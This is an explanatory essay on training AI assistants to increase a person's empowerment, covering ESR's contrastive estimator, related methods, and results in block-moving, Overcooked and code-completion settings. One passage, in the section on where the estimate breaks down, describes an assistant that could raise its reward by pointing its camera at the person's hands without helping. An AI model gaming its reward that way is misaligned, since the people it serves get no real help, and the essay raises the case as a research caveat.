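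Skill at reaching goals also depends on what counts as reaching one. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of goal: those that give reward repeatedly for as long as the agent is there, those it must reach at an exact time, and those it must reach before a deadline. The paper proves that the best policy can differ between these types, even in the same environment. For example, an agent that has to cross a river can try a jump that rarely succeeds or take a slower bridge, and the better choice depends on the deadline. The paper also proves that each type of goal has a matching measure of influence. In each case, how strongly the agent's future depends on the goal it is given limits how much an observer can learn from the agent's skills.

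The random stopping time matches the goals that give reward repeatedly, so it suits someone who wants to sit in the garden all afternoon better than someone who has to catch a train.

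## Learning the reward from representations of future states

Rewarding an assistant for a person's effective empowerment requires calculating, at every step, the probability of each future state both with and without knowledge of the person's action. A program could store these probabilities in a table for a very small room. A five-by-five grid with one person and two interchangeable boxes has 6,900 possible arrangements, but with ten boxes it has about 49 million, and the table would have to include the chance of getting from each arrangement to every other. These probabilities also depend on how the person behaves, and the assistant has no formula for the person's behaviour.

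Simulation can still be used to estimate empowerment in small worlds. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* does this on five-by-five grids by sampling futures three steps ahead, and notes that exact calculation is intractable in high-dimensional environments. ESR, the algorithm in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead learns the ratio of the two probabilities. The measure depends only on this ratio, so ESR doesn't learn either probability separately.

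### Values for states instead of rewards

ESR stands for Empowerment via Successor Representations. A successor representation describes a state by what tends to come after it. The blog post *successor representations explained* introduces the idea as value learning over states instead of rewards. The ordinary value of a state follows the recursion V(s) = R(s) + γ × (average value of the next state). If the reward is 1 in one particular state and 0 everywhere else, the same recursion gives the expected discounted time the agent will spend in that state.

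Suppose the person is in a hall, and at each step they are equally likely to stay there or move to the kitchen for good. Let m be the probability that the future state s⁺ is the kitchen, with γ = 0.9. Half the time, the person moves to the kitchen on the next step, so s⁺ is the kitchen. Otherwise they are still in the hall, where there is a 10% chance that the process stops and s⁺ is the hall, and a 90% chance that it starts again. So m = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × m, which gives m ≈ 0.91. The successor representation of the hall is therefore 91% kitchen and 9% hall. A designer who later learned the reward for each room could weight the rewards by these probabilities to get the average reward at s⁺, without learning anything more about how the person moves.

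With 49 million states, such a list is as impractical as the table. ESR compresses it into short vectors, one for each situation and one for each future state. It learns these vectors so that the inner product of a situation's vector and a future state's vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is high when that state is especially likely to follow that situation.

### Matching moments with their futures

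ESR trains neural networks to produce three representations, each a vector of 100 numbers:

- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) represents the current state together with the actions of the assistant and the person.
- φ′(s, aᴿ) represents the current state and the assistant's action, but leaves out the person's.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a future state.

The training works like a matching exercise. The program draws N moments from recorded experience and, for each one, a state from later in the same recording, a geometrically distributed number of steps ahead. This gives N real pairs. A moment combined with the later state from any other pair is a mismatched pair. If xᵢ is the vector for moment i and yⱼ is the vector for future state j, the training maximises

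L = Σᵢ [ log( exp(xᵢᵀyᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢᵀyⱼ) ) + log( exp(xᵢᵀyᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼᵀyᵢ) ) ]

where xᵀy is the inner product. This is the symmetrised form of InfoNCE, a standard objective in contrastive learning (NCE is short for noise-contrastive estimation). To read the first fraction, imagine guessing which of the N futures belongs to moment i, and choosing each with probability proportional to the exponential of its inner product. The fraction is the chance of guessing right. The other fraction is the chance of picking the right moment for a given future.

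With four pairs and untrained vectors whose inner products are all zero, each fraction is 1/4. If training raises the inner product of every real pair to 3 and leaves the others at zero, each fraction becomes e³/(e³ + 3), or about 87%. ESR calculates the objective once with φ supplying the vectors for the moments and once with φ′, using the same ψ both times, and adds the results.

### Why the difference measures influence

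A network that does this exercise perfectly has learned a probability ratio. Suppose that one of the N candidate futures really followed moment x and the others come from elsewhere in the record. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate g is the real one is proportional to P(g | x)/P(g), where P(g) is how common g is in the record as a whole. A state that is likely after x but common everywhere is weak evidence of a match, while one that is likely after x and rare elsewhere is strong evidence. The objective is highest when the guesses follow these probabilities, so the exponential of the inner product has to be proportional to the ratio. At convergence this gives

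φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ)ᵀψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(g) ] − log C₁

φ′(s, aᴿ)ᵀψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, aᴿ) / P(g) ] − log C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Both halves of the objective are necessary for this. On its own, the half that picks a future for each moment would allow a different offset for every moment, because a number added to all of a moment's inner products cancels out of the fraction. The half that picks a moment for each future would allow a different offset for every future. Only a single constant is compatible with both. An offset that varied between moments would end up in the assistant's reward and could make some situations look more empowering than they are.

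Subtracting one equation from the other removes P(g):

(φ − φ′)ᵀψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(g | s, aᴿ) ] + log(C₂/C₁)

The first term on the right is the logarithm whose average is the influence of the person's action. ESR therefore uses the left side as the assistant's reward, with the future state drawn from the record:

r = (φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) − φ′(s, aᴿ))ᵀψ(s⁺)

Training does not determine the constants, because adding the same number to every inner product leaves the objective unchanged. Myers and colleagues point out that the best policy stays the same, since the reward shifts by the same amount at every step. This holds when all episodes have the same length, but if the assistant could end an episode early, a positive shift would favour longer episodes and a negative one shorter episodes.

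In the slippery floor example from earlier, the person is equally likely to step towards the door or the window, and reaches the one they chose with probability 0.9. Suppose that, in the whole record, the future state is the door 25% of the time and the window 5% of the time. The table shows the two possible results when the person steps towards the door, with both constants left out.

| Where the person ends up | Probability | φᵀψ | φ′ᵀψ | Reward |
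|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | 0.9 | ln(0.9/0.25) = 1.28 | ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.69 | +0.59 |
| At the window | 0.1 | ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.69 | ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30 | −1.61 |

The average reward is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or 0.37 nats (the 0.53 bits calculated earlier). One of the two places is much more common than the other, but this does not affect the reward. A step towards the window gives the same average. If boxes block both ways, the outcome is the same whatever the person tries, so φ and φ′ have the same inner product with every future and the reward is always zero. Over many episodes, an assistant that clears the boxes therefore collects more reward than one that leaves them.

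A single reward is a poor guide to a person's influence. In this example its standard deviation is 0.66, almost twice its average. The noise is worse for someone with strong habits. The person from earlier with four free squares steps towards the door 97% of the time and onto each of the other three squares 1% of the time. If the future state is simply the next square, the usual step earns ln(1/0.97), or 0.03 nats, and each of the others earns ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. The three rare steps together contribute 0.14 of the average of 0.17 nats, so a short recording can easily give a misleading estimate of the person's influence.

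### The training loop and its variants

ESR starts with random networks and repeats three operations until the assistant stops improving:

1. The person and the assistant act together for an episode, and the program stores the recording.
2. The program updates φ, φ′ and ψ with the matching exercise.
3. The program calculates rewards from the updated vectors and uses reinforcement learning to improve the assistant's policy.

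For the last of these, Myers and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of its long-run value. The assistant's reward is meaningless at first and keeps changing as the vectors improve. In a block-moving puzzle, though, the estimated influence quickly became positive and stayed so for the rest of training. Each run took five to ten hours on one graphics processor. The person in these runs was simulated, but the algorithm needs only the person's actions, not the formula that produces them.

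The definition of effective empowerment doesn't include the assistant's current action, but ESR uses it as an input to both φ and φ′. Myers and colleagues trained a version without this input, and it learned noticeably less well, especially in puzzles with many boxes. They suggest that including the action reduces noise in the estimate and makes it easier to tell real futures from mismatched ones.

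Including the move also changes what ESR measures, although their paper does not discuss this. Suppose an assistant tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to reverse the person's controls. The person doesn't know the result, so they cannot steer, and their influence is zero by the original definition. ESR records a full bit of influence, because once the result of the toss is given, the person's action determines where they go. In general, when both agents choose their actions independently in a given state, ESR's figure is at least as high as the original one. The difference comes only from the assistant's present move, since ESR still averages over its later ones. Even so, ESR gives an assistant less reason to be predictable than the original definition does.

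The short-sighted assistant described earlier shows why the reinforcement learning step is necessary. Its reward measured influence over a distant future state, but the assistant ignored the rewards it could earn later.

Myers and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise by removing the random future state from the reward. They assumed that the vectors ψ, taken over all future states, follow a standard bell curve in every direction (a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1). The average reward then has a closed form:

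C₁ × exp(‖φ‖²/2) × (φ − φ′)ᵀφ

where ‖φ‖ is the length of φ. This version worked less well in practice, which Myers and colleagues attribute to the extra structure that the assumption demands of the vectors.

The assumption and the inner products cannot both be exact. Together they imply that the futures of each moment follow a bell curve of the assumed width, centred on that moment's φ. Combining bell curves with different centres gives a wider distribution than each of them, so the overall distribution could have the assumed width only if all the centres coincided. Every moment would then have the same distribution of futures. The factor in front should equal 1 whenever the assumption holds, but in a real network it grows exponentially with the squared length of φ, so it can give some moments enormous rewards for reasons unrelated to influence.

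### Where the estimate breaks down

During training, ESR has to observe the person's actions because φ takes them as an input. The trained assistant doesn't need to observe them, since it chooses its own actions from the state alone.

Even fully visible actions can be uninformative. Someone who always does the same thing in the same situation has no effective empowerment, so ESR's reward is zero whether or not boxes are in the way. ESR gets a learning signal only if the person's goals vary without showing up in the state, or the person acts with some randomness, which produces what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call "goal-blind influence".

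Another assumption is that the person and the assistant observe the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could get reward without helping. For example, a robot that controls its own camera could keep it pointed at the person's hands. The person's actions determine almost everything in that image, so the measured influence would be high regardless of what was happening in the rest of the room.

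The vectors may also use some of their 100 numbers to encode things that nobody in the room controls. A clock on the wall is useful in the matching exercise, because a moment at ten o'clock goes with a future at five past ten. The clock cancels out of the reward if both φ and φ′ account for it perfectly, but encoding it leaves less room for everything else. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) finds that representations learned through empowerment capture only the aspects of the environment that matter for control. Its analysis covers agents that observe the full state, and it applies when empowerment itself is the training objective. ESR trains its vectors to predict futures and calculates empowerment afterwards, so nothing in the training removes information about the clock.

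#### Old recordings

The probabilities in ESR's ratio depend on how both agents currently behave. If the assistant used to wander about with a box and now keeps the doorway clear, estimates from old recordings will be too low for how reliably a step towards the door succeeds. ESR stores its experience, but Myers and colleagues describe it as on-policy, meaning it has to learn from what the current assistant does. A real person would therefore have to spend many hours working with a helper that is still learning by trial and error.

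In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, where a single agent learns to increase its own empowerment, Ji and colleagues dealt with the same problem by keeping separate stores of experience. In their simulations of a four-legged robot, the policies learned from up to 10 million steps, but the network that estimates influence learned only from the latest 3,334 episodes, or about 1.3 million steps. Reinforcement learning can correct for old experience because it uses the recorded consequences of each action, one step at a time. The matching exercise has no such correction, because a real pair can span a hundred steps of outdated behaviour.

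#### The size of the batch

An InfoNCE estimate also cannot exceed log N, where N is the number of futures the network chooses from, however much information there really is. Random guessing picks the right future one time in N, so even a perfect network can improve on chance only by a factor of N. With 256 pairs in a batch, the limit is 5.5 nats. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) tested an estimator that compares each real action with only seven alternatives, which limits it to log 8, or 2.1 nats.

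This can still be a problem for ESR, even though its reward comes from the inner products, which have no fixed limit. The influence of one action cannot exceed the variety of the person's actions, which is at most 1.8 nats for six possible actions. But ESR calculates this small number by subtracting two potentially large ones. In a world with millions of states, a given future might be 100,000 times as likely after a particular moment as in the record as a whole, and 180,000 times as likely once the person's action is taken into account. The difference between the logarithms is again 0.59. In a batch of 256, a perfect network would pick the right future about 99.75% of the time without the action as input and 99.86% of the time with it. Both tasks are so easy that training does little to make the difference accurate.

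Garg and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of estimate is noisy. One of their comparison methods has almost the same design as ESR, with one network for the state and action, one for the state alone and a shared one for future states. They trained it on stored recordings of a simulated robot in a maze and of the same robot with a football. It produced a reasonable but noisy map of empowerment that captured only the coarser trends. The method with seven alternatives avoids subtracting large numbers, since all the actions it compares start from the same state, but it did not produce a reasonable map. Neither result tests ESR directly, because both methods used stored recordings of one agent and somewhat different objectives.

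### Learning from stored recordings

Garg and colleagues' own method estimates potential empowerment without fresh experience, at least for a single agent. It uses a fixed set of recordings and does not require knowledge of the policy that produced them. The agent has 50 skills, and its empowerment in a state is the most information its choice of skill could give about s⁺. This is hard to estimate because the recordings do not show what the agent would do with a newly learned skill.

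Temporal-difference learning, which updates an estimate for one state from the estimate for the next, gets around this. For an agent that uses skill z, the probability of a future state obeys the recursion

P(s⁺ | s, a, z) = (1 − γ) × [1 if s⁺ = s, otherwise 0] + γ × average of P(s⁺ | s′, z)

where s′ is the next state. (In this version, the process can also stop in the current state.) A recording has to supply only the single step from s to s′, and the current estimate for the skill covers everything after that. Suppose one recording shows a walk from the hall to a junction, and another shows a walk from the junction to the garden. The recursion can then work out that the garden is reachable from the hall, although nobody has walked the whole way. ESR's matching exercise cannot do this, because both halves of a real pair come from the same recording.

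The method trains the skills at the same time. It adjusts each skill's actions to make the futures the 50 skills lead to easier to tell apart, and subtracts a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. It also adds a little noise to every action so that tiny differences don't count as influence. Without noise, a predictable agent in a continuous world would get the maximum score as soon as no two of its skills passed through exactly the same point, even if their paths were almost identical.

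No one can calculate the true empowerment in such environments, so Garg and colleagues checked whether the estimates were high where one would expect. In the maze, estimated empowerment was highest at the junctions of corridors and fell in the dead ends. With the football, it was highest near the ball and dropped as soon as the robot kicked the ball away. It also fell sharply at the entrance to a teleporter that sends the agent to a random exit. For a robot arm, it was higher just after grasping a block than while carrying the block through the air, because the gripper has to stay closed to hold it.

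The penalty for unfamiliar actions needs careful tuning. In one set of recordings, the robot did almost nothing near the ball except dribble it. When the researchers made the penalty ten times as large, every skill dribbled there too, and the map showed low empowerment near the ball, where it should have peaked. Recordings of people would often have the same lack of variety. If everyone in the recordings walks straight through a doorway, the method could estimate that a doorway offers no choice.

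Garg and colleagues then used the estimates to help agents explore when learning new tasks. They gave each agent a bonus based on the highest empowerment it reached at any point in an episode, so it lost nothing by leaving a state where empowerment was high. Adding empowerment directly to the reward can keep an agent in such a state. The bonus improved learning in five of nine combinations of task and recordings and did no harm in the others. A similar bonus might suit assistants, since AvE's copilot hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large, but these experiments did not test agents that were helping someone.

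To serve a person, the method would need recordings that include the actions of both the person and an assistant. It would also need a model of the person, because the recursion depends on what happens after s′. For a single agent, the policy being trained provides this information, but an assistant cannot train the person's policy. It could learn to imitate the person from the recordings and estimate their effective empowerment, though the recordings would not show how the person responds to an assistant that behaves in a new way. If it instead trained 50 imaginary skills on the person's behalf, it would measure what a highly practised agent could do in the person's place, including things the person does not know how to do.

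### Counting the skills an agent can carry out

SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), the algorithm that Ji and colleagues developed in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, does learn by trial and error. It treats a state as empowering if the agent can carry out many different skills from there. A network looks at where the agent started and where it is later, and tries to identify the skill in use. The skill policy earns a reward when the network succeeds:

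log [ q(z | s₀, s⁺) / p(z) ]

Here q is the probability the network assigns to the correct skill z, and p is the probability of z beforehand. On average, this reward cannot exceed the information the skill provides about the future state, so it gives a conservative estimate of empowerment. SEE averages the predicted reward over eight random skills and passes the result to another policy, which is used only to reach states where the estimate is high. In the robot experiments, that policy controlled the first 100 steps of each episode and a random skill controlled the remaining 300. When the researchers trained the two policies in separate episodes, the agent no longer found the high-empowerment states reliably.

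The network that identifies skills also learns with InfoNCE, but uses only the half of the objective that compares skills with one another. Its output therefore contains an offset that depends on the starting state and the later state, which SEE has to subtract. Subtracting it discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues phased the correction in gradually. In a faster implementation of the survival game Crafter, SEE unlocked the most achievements without the correction, more than nine out of 22, but the reward was no longer an estimate of empowerment. With the correction, SEE reached seven or eight, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without a task reward.

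More measured information did not always mean more interesting behaviour. In the football environment, Ji and colleagues compared SEE with a version whose network could combine the starting and later states in any way. The ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares with the flexible network and 539 with the standard one. The flexible network could identify skills from minute differences between states, so the skills barely had to move the ball. SEE limits this by adding noise to the network's input states. ESR has no comparable safeguard. In Myers and colleagues' experiments, everything moves in whole squares, so minute differences hardly arise, but they would in a real kitchen.

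SEE would be harder to adapt to assistance than its division of labour suggests. Even if an assistant reached the empowering states and left the skills to the person, training SEE's network would still require knowing which skill is in use. For an artificial agent, the program picks the skill, so it is known. A person's equivalent is an intention, which the assistant cannot see, so it would have to ask people to follow instructions or infer what they meant to do. Empowerment was supposed to avoid the need for such inference. ESR avoids it by measuring the influence of individual actions, which a camera or a keyboard can often record.

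Another obstacle is the amount of experience required. SEE needed about a billion steps in the survival game, which would take a person acting ten times a second more than three years. In that game it also copied the current state to try several skills from the same point, which requires a simulator. A simulated person could provide both the steps and the copies, but the estimate would then be of the simulated person's skills, and would help a real person only as far as the two could do the same things.

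## Results in block-moving and cooking games

Myers and colleagues also used simulated people to test ESR. Their paper, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, uses Du and colleagues' block-moving puzzle, with more boxes, and a cooking game called Overcooked. ESR tied with AvE in the easiest puzzle and did best in all the other tests. Several of the rival assistants did worse than one that acted at random, so beating them is weaker evidence than it first appears.

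### Two boxes to ten

The person again has to reach a goal square on a small grid, here five by five. Du and colleagues used two boxes. Myers and colleagues also tried five, seven and ten, and ten boxes cover 40% of the floor. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds (separate training runs that start from different random numbers) and compared ESR with four other assistants:

- AvE, which estimates empowerment from simulated random futures.
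- Goal inference, taken from Du and colleagues, which estimates which square the person wants and needs a model of how the grid works.
- Reward inference, which uses a method called IQ-Learn to learn Q-values from the person's behaviour and then works backwards to the reward.
- A random assistant, which ignores the person.

With two boxes, people helped by ESR and by AvE earned similar rewards, though ESR took longer to learn. That is unsurprising, because AvE can simulate futures from the start, while ESR's reward is uninformative until its networks have been partly trained. With more boxes, ESR did significantly better than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on everything except the two-box puzzle. The paper presents these results as learning curves without a table of final scores, so ESR's lead is hard to quantify.

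A trained assistant can do worse than a random one, possibly because it settles into a routine that leaves a box in the person's way. The person may then be stuck for the rest of the episode. A random assistant keeps shuffling the boxes, so no obstruction lasts long. Myers and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The comparison may also understate what the older methods can do. Myers and colleagues describe AvE by its variance proxy, which was slower than counting distinct outcomes in Du and colleagues' experiments. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that AvE is also very sensitive to the length of its look-ahead. The 2024 paper does not report results for different look-aheads or specify which candidate goals the goal-inference assistant considered, although the choice of goals mattered a great deal in the original puzzle.

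The learning curves cover about 250,000 steps with two boxes and 1.5 million with ten. At one move per second, 1.5 million steps would take a real person more than 17 days without a break.

### Overcooked and its simulated cook

Overcooked is a simplified version of a commercial video game. Micah Carroll and colleagues built it in 2019 to study cooperation between people and AI, and it has since become a standard test. Two cooks share a kitchen and serve as much onion soup as they can before time runs out. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The instructions that *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that adapt to new partners, gave its human players describe the recipe:

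1. The cooks put three onions in a pot, which starts the soup cooking.
2. They wait until a timer reaches 20.
3. One of them brings a dish to the pot, fills it and serves the soup.

The cooks cannot stand on the same square, so a badly placed partner can bring the whole kitchen to a halt.

In the ESR experiments, the "person" was a program trained by behavioural cloning, which means it learned to predict what human players did in recorded games and acted on those predictions. Myers and colleagues took the program from Laidlaw and Dragan's earlier work on the Boltzmann policy distribution. Unlike a perfect planner, the program makes some of the mistakes that people make. The assistant receives the state of the kitchen as an image-like grid and has to learn what matters in it without being told that the goal is to make soup.

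The experiments cover three of the game's five standard layouts. Cramped Room is a small kitchen shared by both cooks. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), either cook can do every step there, and the main difficulty is staying out of each other's way, though Myers and colleagues say the person has to pass ingredients through a narrow corridor. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a loop and get stuck if they meet head-on. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate area with everything needed to make soup, but some things are closer to one cook than to the other.

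The table gives the average scores. The paper does not state the number of seeds for Asymmetric Advantages or any margin of error for the random assistant.

| Layout | Seeds | Random | ESR | AvE | Reward inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Not stated | 59.36 | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 60.33 ± 0.26 |
| Coordination Ring | 5 | 6.02 | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.96 ± 0.20 |
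| Cramped Room | 15 | 69.26 | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 39.24 ± 0.35 |

The paper also omits the number of points per soup, which varies between versions of the game. A soup is worth 20 points in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) but 1 point in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025). If it was worth 20 here, a score of 91 means between four and five soups per game, and a score of 8.4 means less than one soup every two games. On that assumption, every assistant, including ESR, failed to deliver any soup in most Coordination Ring games.

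### A random assistant is hard to beat

The random assistant is the most informative comparison because it came second in two of the three layouts and nearly tied for second in the other. ESR beat it by 21% in Asymmetric Advantages, 40% in Coordination Ring and 32% in Cramped Room. At 20 points per soup, that is about one extra soup per game in Cramped Room, but only one every eight games in Coordination Ring.

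If the margins are standard errors, as they are in the paper's learning curves, ESR's lead over the random assistant is 5.4 standard errors in Cramped Room, 3.4 in Coordination Ring and 2.4 in Asymmetric Advantages. With five runs, a lead has to exceed about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. The result for Coordination Ring passes, while the one for Asymmetric Advantages would need at least nine runs. (These figures treat the random assistant's score as exact, which flatters ESR slightly.)

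AvE scored only 5.13 in Cramped Room, although the simulated cook can make soup there without help and the pair scored 69 when the partner moved at random. AvE's assistant must therefore be getting in the cook's way nearly all the time. Myers and colleagues write that AvE does no better than a random controller, which is true but understates the harm it did. The table has no score for the cook working alone or with a partner who stands in a corner, so it does not show whether the random assistant helps at all. ESR's advantage might come partly from carrying onions and partly from being less of an obstacle.

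Reward inference scored about the same as the random assistant in two layouts. In Cramped Room it scored 30 points less than the 69 an assistant could get by moving at random, without learning anything about the cook's wishes. Overcooked ought to suit reward inference, because the cook always wants the same thing and a programmer could write down the reward in one line. The low score therefore suggests a problem with this way of extracting a reward, or with training an assistant on the result, rather than a limit on what anyone could infer from watching a cook.

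The Minecraft experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues show how much the implementation can matter. They trained two kinds of assistant for a house-building game, with the same simulated player and hidden goals. Working alone, the player completed 70.8% of the house in 200 actions. An assistant with a memory of past steps, trained with the popular reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, contributed nothing to the house. After several improvements, the best PPO assistant contributed 7.2%. AssistanceZero, which learns to predict the goal separately from deciding what to do, contributed 27%, and the player then needed only 158 actions. Testing only the PPO assistants might have suggested that inferring goals doesn't work in this game. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because most early attempts to place or break blocks were mistakes, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

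ESR has therefore outperformed one implementation of reward inference and one of goal inference. Du and colleagues' grid experiments included an assistant that knew the goal, which showed how much help was possible. There is no similar figure for Overcooked, such as how well an assistant trained directly on the soup score performs with the same cook, so it is unclear whether ESR's 91 points in Cramped Room are close to the best achievable score or far below it.

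### Which pot to fill

Myers and colleagues give an example of what ESR learns in Coordination Ring. One pot is empty and another, at the top of the kitchen, is nearly full. The assistant waits until the cook drops an onion into the empty pot, then adds one to the same pot. The researchers say the assistant follows the cook's lead because it is trying to maximise the effect of the cook's actions.

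An assistant rewarded for soup would probably top up the other pot, because a soup would then start cooking sooner. But if the assistant copies the cook, the cook's choice of pot determines where two onions go instead of one, so the cook has more influence. In Salge and Polani's simulation, the robot that copied a person's movements gave the person control in much the same way. Copying is useful when the cook has chosen well, and the cook doesn't have to work around an assistant with its own plan, but it doubles the mistake if the cook has chosen badly. The paper describes a single example and doesn't report how often the assistant copies the cook or whether this accounts for its higher score.

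### Real cooks and the theorem's conditions

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test ESR with real people, whose behaviour may differ from the simulated cook's. Experience with other Overcooked agents suggests that such differences matter. *OvercookedV2* describes people playing with agents that Carroll and colleagues had trained, some of them alongside a model of human players. Even in Cramped Room, the agents stopped making progress if a person did something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. They stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, although they could do every remaining step.

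People also adjust to their partners, unlike a cloned cook with a fixed policy. In the studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from one game to the next as they worked out a shared strategy. Pairs of a person and an AI agent started at a high level and stayed there, because the agent could do most of the work alone. The researchers therefore counted the dishes each partner delivered, and found that their shares varied while the total stayed about the same. The ESR results include only the total. It would be useful to know whether the cook did more or less of the cooking, since the method is supposed to increase a person's influence. Myers and colleagues also mention studying a person who learns alongside the assistant, but they do not report separate results for this.

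The experiments don't test the theorem either, because they don't meet its conditions. The theorem requires a discount factor close to 1, but the standard version of ESR used 0.9. If ESR also sampled future states with this factor, only about one in eight was more than 20 steps ahead, the time a soup takes to cook. The theorem also assumes that the human's goals are spread evenly over the states and that the human is Boltzmann-rational, but the cook always wants to serve soup and imitates recorded players. ESR's success in these games therefore doesn't depend on the theorem being true.

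The experiments also don't show whether an assistant would help more if its reward were the person's potential empowerment. Garg and colleagues point out that this can be far higher than the figure that methods like ESR estimate. The theory by Ji and colleagues doesn't answer the question, since they tested it on small grids with a single agent.

### Later tests in similar games

Several Overcooked studies from 2025 and 2026 train agents to work with unfamiliar partners, but they use the team's score as the reward. ESR never receives the score, so the results are not directly comparable. Some of the studies' methods would still test ESR better. In *CooT*, for example, people played with seven different agents in each of three layouts. *NestRL* (2026) uses a kitchen with six ingredients and three recipes, where the cooks have to cooperate. An assistant there could be uncertain which recipe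 its partner had in mind, which cannot happen in a game where everyone makes onion soup. Forced Coordination, one of the two standard layouts that the ESR experiments left out, would also be a useful test, because neither cook can make a soup there without the other.

One could test the central idea by measuring the person's empowerment in the same way under several assistants and checking whether the person earns more reward with the assistants that give them more influence. Myers and colleagues tracked estimated influence while training ESR, but did not publish the same measurement for AvE, reward inference or the random assistant.

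*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* provides a little of this evidence, from another block-moving game in which a simulated user has to pick up a key before entering the goal. In one layout, the researchers compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment, one that also gave weight to a second person's empowerment, and one that acted at random. The user had the most empowerment and the most reward with the first assistant, and the least of both with the random one. Empowerment and reward therefore rose together, as the case for empowerment requires. However, the comparison covered only one layout and three assistants. The researchers also estimated empowerment from simulated futures three steps long instead of using ESR, and counted only the user's influence over their own position.

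## Coding assistants trained on the empowerment idea

None of the ESR experiments involved real people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, October 2025), written by the five ESR researchers and one new colleague, applies the idea to a kind of assistant that programmers already use, a code editor that suggests how to continue the program they are typing. Its method, Empower, trains a language model to type the predictable parts of a program and then stop, leaving the next decision to the person. In a small study, most programmers preferred the trained model to the same model without this training. But Empower is only loosely related to the reward in ESR, because it uses a limit on the person's influence over a single step to select training text, and no part of it maximises empowerment over time.

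### Typing the predictable part

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a bracket, and gives every possible next token a probability. Empower uses these probabilities to turn finished programs into training examples:

1. Cut a program at a random point. The n tokens before the cut, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, are the state.
2. Use a language model, π̂, to calculate how likely the text after the cut was.
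3. Keep the longest stretch of that text whose negative log likelihood is below a threshold η. Its length is the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(ℓₙ₊₁, …, ℓₙ₊ᵢ | ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) < η.
4. Train the assistant to produce this stretch when it sees the text before the cut.

A token that the model gives a probability of 100% adds nothing to the negative log likelihood, and a token with a probability of 50% adds 1 bit. If the total stays below η, the whole stretch has a probability above 2^−η. In the main simulations η was 0.32, which corresponds to a probability of 80%.

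Suppose that someone has written a program to print the second-largest number in a list, and the cut falls just after `map(`:

```python
nums = list(map(int, input().split()))
nums.sort()
print(nums[-2])
```

The table shows how the calculation might go, with invented probabilities.

| Text after the cut | Probability given everything before it | Probability of the whole stretch | Negative log likelihood (bits) |
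|---|---|---|---|
| `int, input().split()))` | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.1 |
| `nums` on the next line | 0.20 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| `.sort()` | 0.60 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| `print(nums[-2])` | 0.05 | 0.006 | 7.5 |

With η = 0.32, the training example ends with the first line. The assistant learns to finish the code that reads the input and leave the next line to the person, who might want to sort the numbers, add them up or do something else. With η = 4, the value used in the study with real people, a stretch needs a probability of only 1 in 16 to be included. The training example would then include `nums.sort()`, which is a decision about how to solve the problem.

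The threshold also limits the length of a stretch, because the negative log likelihood is summed over its tokens. If every token has a probability of 99%, a stretch can have at most 22 tokens with η = 0.32 and 275 with η = 4.

The model that calculates the probabilities is the assistant before training, and it is given only the code, not the problem the code is meant to solve. Ellis and colleagues call withholding the problem crucial. If the model were given the problem, it might be able to predict the person's choice of method, and Empower would then teach the assistant to make that choice.

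### From influence to predictability

Ellis and colleagues start from effective empowerment and shorten the horizon to a single step by setting γ to 0. The action a is the next token the person types, ℓ is the text so far and ℓ⁺ is the text afterwards. As in the room, the person's influence cannot exceed the variety of their actions:

I(a; ℓ⁺ | ℓ) ≤ H(a | ℓ)

The entropy on the right is the average of −log p(a) over everything the person might type, so a single token from a recorded program gives a rough estimate of it. Replacing the person's unknown probabilities with the language model's gives

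I(a; ℓ⁺ | ℓ) ≲ −log π̂(a | ℓ)

A low value means the person would have little influence by typing the token themselves, so they lose little if the assistant types it.

One sample can be misleading. For the person who takes the same step 97% of the time, the entropy is 0.24 bits, but a single sample gives either 0.04 or 6.6. A programmer with similar habits faces the same choice every time, yet Empower would train the assistant on the usual option and leave out the rare ones. (Using a language model in place of the person does not make the estimate too low on average. Any mismatch between their probabilities adds a KL divergence to the entropy.)

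With text, a person's influence over the next state equals the entropy of their typing, or how unpredictable it is, because the new text ℓ⁺ shows which token they just typed. Choosing among three equally likely names for a variable therefore counts for 1.58 bits, as much as choosing among three equally likely ways to solve the problem.

So text can be unpredictable without having any useful influence. Just as Ji and colleagues counted only the inventory in a survival game, the designer of a coding assistant could count only what the program does when it runs. Variable names would then have no influence. Predictable text can also matter a lot. If a programmer nearly always writes `<` where `<=` would make the program fail, typing `<` has little effective empowerment, but an assistant that typed `<=` instead would break the program.

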